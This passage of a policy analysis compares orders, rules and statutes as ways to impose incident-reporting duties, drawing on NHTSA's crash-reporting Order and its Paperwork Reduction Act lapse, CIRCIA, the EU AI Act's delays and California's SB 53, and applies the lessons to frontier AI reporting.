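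A proposed rule can also be withdrawn before it takes effect. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme for overseeing automated vehicles, and it withdrew the proposal in June 2026. NHTSA could avoid a gap in crash reporting by reissuing the Order, as it has done twice, but its leaders would again have to decide that they wanted the Order.

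Congress could set the reporting requirements by statute. Souweidane (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, lists changing them among Congress's options, along with leaving federal policy as it is or scaling it back. In May 2026 a House committee approved a transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, that would require operators of automated commercial vehicles to report incidents. A different agency, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, would oversee this reporting, so the bill would not replace the Order for cars.

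### The lapse in paperwork approval

The Order also has a less obvious expiry date, that of its approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. The Act requires a federal agency to get OMB's approval before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions. Approval lasts at most three years, and OMB assigns each approved collection a control number, which for the Order is 2127-0754. Without a valid number, nobody has to respond, and a company can use its absence as a complete defence against a penalty.

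The Order and the approval have run on different schedules:

| Date | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| June 29, 2021 | NHTSA issues the Order | Order due to expire in June 2024 |
| June 30, 2021 | OMB grants emergency approval | Approval lasts six months |
| March 6, 2023 | OMB grants a three-year approval | Approval due to end in March 2026 |
| April 5, 2023 | NHTSA issues the second amendment | Order due to expire in April 2026 |
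| April 24, 2025 | NHTSA issues the third amendment | Order due to expire in April 2028 |
| March 4, 2026 | NHTSA invites comments on an "extension" | Approval has only days or weeks left |
| May 26, 2026 | NHTSA requests a "reinstatement" | Approval has apparently lapsed |

In March 2026, two days before the third anniversary of OMB's approval, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) opened a 60-day comment period on extending a "currently approved" collection. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires agencies to finish this comment period and send OMB the request at least 60 days before an approval ends, so NHTSA should have started by about November 2025.

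By May, NHTSA was describing the collection as "previously approved" and asking for its reinstatement. Agencies request reinstatement to revive an approval that has ended, so the approval had almost certainly lapsed. In its supporting statement to OMB, NHTSA still described the request as an extension of a current approval, but that wording may be left over from March.

It is unclear whether OMB has renewed the approval. The law gives OMB 60 days to decide on a request like this, and if OMB does not reply, the agency can treat the collection as approved for up to a year, so the gap may have closed by August 2026. In its July 31 notice, NHTSA treats the Order as fully in force but does not mention the approval. Readers can check the control number in OMB's public register.

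The lapse mainly affected enforcement, because a company that failed to report a crash during the gap could argue that it had no duty to respond and that NHTSA cannot fine it. The lapse did not cancel the Order or remove NHTSA's power to issue it. NHTSA appears to have carried on as usual. On May 6, it opened an investigation into the driverless-vehicle company Avride after reviewing video and reports that Avride had filed under the Order. A June 2026 copy of NHTSA's page on the Order still presented reporting as mandatory. It is harder to tell whether other companies filed fewer reports, because the totals in NHTSA's July notice stop at the end of 2025.

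The burden estimate that OMB has to review may make the Order look more burdensome than it is. NHTSA received reports of 517 ADS crashes and 787 Level 2 crashes between June 16 and the end of 2025. At that pace, it would receive reports of about 2,400 crashes a year, but its request to OMB assumes 9,129 first reports. NHTSA says that it allowed for growth and that its Level 2 estimate is consistent with the reports received so far. Some crashes may also produce more than one report. Still, the estimate is almost four times the recent pace.

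Courts have treated duties created by agencies differently from those created by Congress. In *United States v. Smith* (1989), a federal appeals court overturned the convictions of miners who had not filed a plan required by Forest Service rules, because the requirement lacked a valid control number. In *United States v. Hicks* (1991), the same court rejected this defence from a man who had not filed tax returns, because Congress itself had imposed that duty. The duty to report crashes comes from NHTSA's Order, so it looks more like the miners' duty to file a plan.

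The Paperwork Reduction Act does not apply to an investigation of a particular company. NHTSA could therefore have kept questioning Tesla about its late reports during the lapse, but it could have asked only about problems it already knew of.

A federal agency that wanted incident reports from frontier developers would also need OMB approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Even if there are fewer than ten such companies, the agency might still need approval, because OMB's rules presume that a demand covering all or most of an industry reaches ten or more. State laws such as California's SB 53 don't need this approval, because the Act binds only federal agencies.

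### The federal AI reporting duty that ended in 2025

The closest federal parallel for AI ended when the administration changed. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Department of Commerce to require reports from companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations, the figure California later used in SB 53, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of safety tests. This was the first federal requirement for these developers to report regularly to the government, though it did not specifically cover incidents.

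The reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, like the crash reporting order, relied on a broad power in an older statute. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence, so the Commerce Department did not need Congress to pass an AI law first. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025. Commerce then no longer had an instruction to collect the reports, and there was no final rule to keep the requirement in force. The Defense Production Act remained, so a later president could impose a similar duty.

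A new administration could also have repealed NHTSA's Order, so its legal form does not explain why it lasted longer. The two programmes differed more in their politics and in how much officials relied on them. The Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's executive order, which was a prominent part of his AI policy. NHTSA's Order had been running for more than three years, and the agency had used the crash data in many investigations. Commerce had spent about a year setting up its programme and had produced fewer results. An AI agency that requires reports by order should therefore start using them early and publish what it does with them, because a new government may find it easier to end a programme with no visible results.

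### Whether statutes last longer

A statute is harder to repeal than either order, because the legislature has to vote again. But several recent statutes show that a reporting duty can be weakened without being repealed.

New York amended its RAISE Act before any company had to comply with it. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, including much lower fines. The legislature adopted those changes in 2026. New York governors often negotiate such changes before signing a bill, so a developer could not safely have prepared for the version passed in June. NHTSA also narrowed its Order, but only after nearly four years of reports, whereas New York's legislature had no reports to learn from.

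The European Union postponed duties that had been law for two years. Most of the AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending law moved the date to December 2, 2027, for some systems and August 2, 2028, for others. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that the amending law entered into force on July 27, 2026, less than a week before the original deadline. The EU delayed the requirements partly because the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready. The separate duty to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, which had already applied for almost a year, stayed in place. A duty that depends on unfinished standards is therefore easier to postpone than one that companies can already carry out.

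The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) shows how long a statutory reporting duty can take to begin. It requires companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once a final rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes effect. Congress gave CISA two years to propose the rule and another 18 months to finish it. CISA published a proposal in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026. More than three and a half years after President Biden signed the Act, it had not yet required any company to report an incident. NHTSA, by contrast, received reports within weeks of issuing its Order.

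Congress exempted the reporting rules under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) from the Paperwork Reduction Act's approval process, which caused problems for the crash reports. A federal law on AI incidents could include the same exemption.

Federal law can also override, or pre-empt, state statutes. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. Later that year, congressional leaders considered adding pre-emption to the annual defence bill but left it out.

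On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Justice to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft a bill that would pre-empt some of them. He also told the chair of the Federal Communications Commission to begin a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal standard for AI reporting and disclosure that would override conflicting state laws. This last instruction is the most relevant to incident reporting, though it is doubtful that the Commission, which regulates communications, has this power over AI developers.

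An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute. To override one, the administration needs an act of Congress, a federal rule with the force of law or a court victory. California officials were still applying SB 53 in August 2026. But a single act of Congress could still override the California, New York and Illinois laws, so they are not three independent safeguards for incident reporting.

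California's SB 53 allows Cal OES to recognize a federal incident reporting requirement that is at least roughly as strict as the state's. Developers can then comply with state law by following the federal requirement, which reduces duplicate work. The provision would not preserve a reporting duty if Congress pre-empted state laws without creating a federal one.

### Comparing the instruments

This table compares four ways to create a reporting duty. The times are rough estimates, and the first two rows assume that a statute already gives the agency the power it needs.

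| Instrument | Speed | Ease of amendment | Ease of repeal | Exposure to courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency order | Days or weeks | High: the agency issues a new version | High: the agency cancels it or lets it expire | A company can argue that the agency lacks the power or, in federal cases, a valid control number |
| Agency rule | A year or more | Moderate: usually another round of comments | Moderate: the agency needs comments and good reasons | Courts can review the agency's power, procedure and reasons |
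| Statute | Months to years | Low: the legislature has to vote | Low, but Congress can override a state law | Companies can bring constitutional challenges and, against state laws, pre-emption claims |
| Statute with delegated detail | As for a statute, plus a year or more if the duty waits for a rule | High or moderate for details, low for the core duty | Low for the core duty, though an agency may weaken the details | Companies can challenge both the statute and the agency's use of it |

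A rule's main advantage over an order is that the agency has to justify repealing it. In 1981 NHTSA rescinded a requirement for automatic seat belts or air bags in new cars, and in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court held that the agency had not given adequate reasons. If NHTSA put crash reporting into a rule, a later administration that considered the data excessive would have to explain why the investigations and recalls that followed from the reports no longer justified the cost.

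This protection has limits, as two other rules in Covington's review show. In April 2026, after companies complained about the lead time, NHTSA postponed a requirement for seat belt warnings until September 2028. It did so through an interim rule that took effect immediately, less than five months before the requirement for front seats was due to begin. In June the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration abolished a federal duty on commercial drivers to report their own traffic violations to their home state. It had proposed the repeal about a year earlier and received seven relevant comments, six of them in favour. The agency's explanation was reasonable, since states now exchange these records electronically, but the example shows that a reporting duty in a rule can end fairly quietly if nobody defends it.

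A company might challenge an order in court by arguing that a permanent duty on a whole industry is really a rule, and that NHTSA should have followed the longer rulemaking procedure. NHTSA has a good answer, because the Safety Act expressly allows it to demand reports by general order. An AI agency with vaguer authority would be in a weaker position, especially since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

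Disclosure statutes can also raise free speech objections. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The court considered this compelled speech on controversial subjects. A confidential report stating when an agent entered a hospital's network would probably be easier to defend, because it concerns facts about a specific event. A demand for the developer's opinion on catastrophic risk might be harder to defend, which is another reason to use observable events as reporting triggers.

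For frontier AI, a statute that lets an agency set the details seems the best choice where a legislature is willing to pass one. SB 53 only partly does this. The Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year but can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to vote again to correct a reporting trigger that proved too narrow. NHTSA has been able to rewrite its own trigger within weeks. If California had given Cal OES a similar power, the agency could have responded to the Hugging Face breach by adding unauthorized access to outside systems to the list of reportable events.

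The delegation needs limits, because an agency that can add a reporting trigger may also be able to remove one. A legislature could put a few core triggers and a deadline in the statute, let the agency add to them by order, and require a full rulemaking before the agency narrowed any requirement. The agency could then close gaps quickly. It could still drop reports that proved useless, as NHTSA did in 2025, but it would have to show from its own records that they were.

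The statute should also set the date reporting begins, and the core duty should apply from then even if the agency has not finished its rules. Under CIRCIA, mandatory reporting cannot begin until CISA finishes its rules. If the statute set a date and included a basic form, reporting would start on time, and any delay in the rules would only keep the first version of the system in place for longer.

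If no legislature will act, an agency that already has the power to require reports can start with an order. It should begin work on a permanent rule in the first year, while the officials who wanted the reports are still in office. NHTSA has collected crash reports for more than five years without finishing a permanent rule, so the reporting duty will end unless the agency's leaders renew the Order by April 2028.
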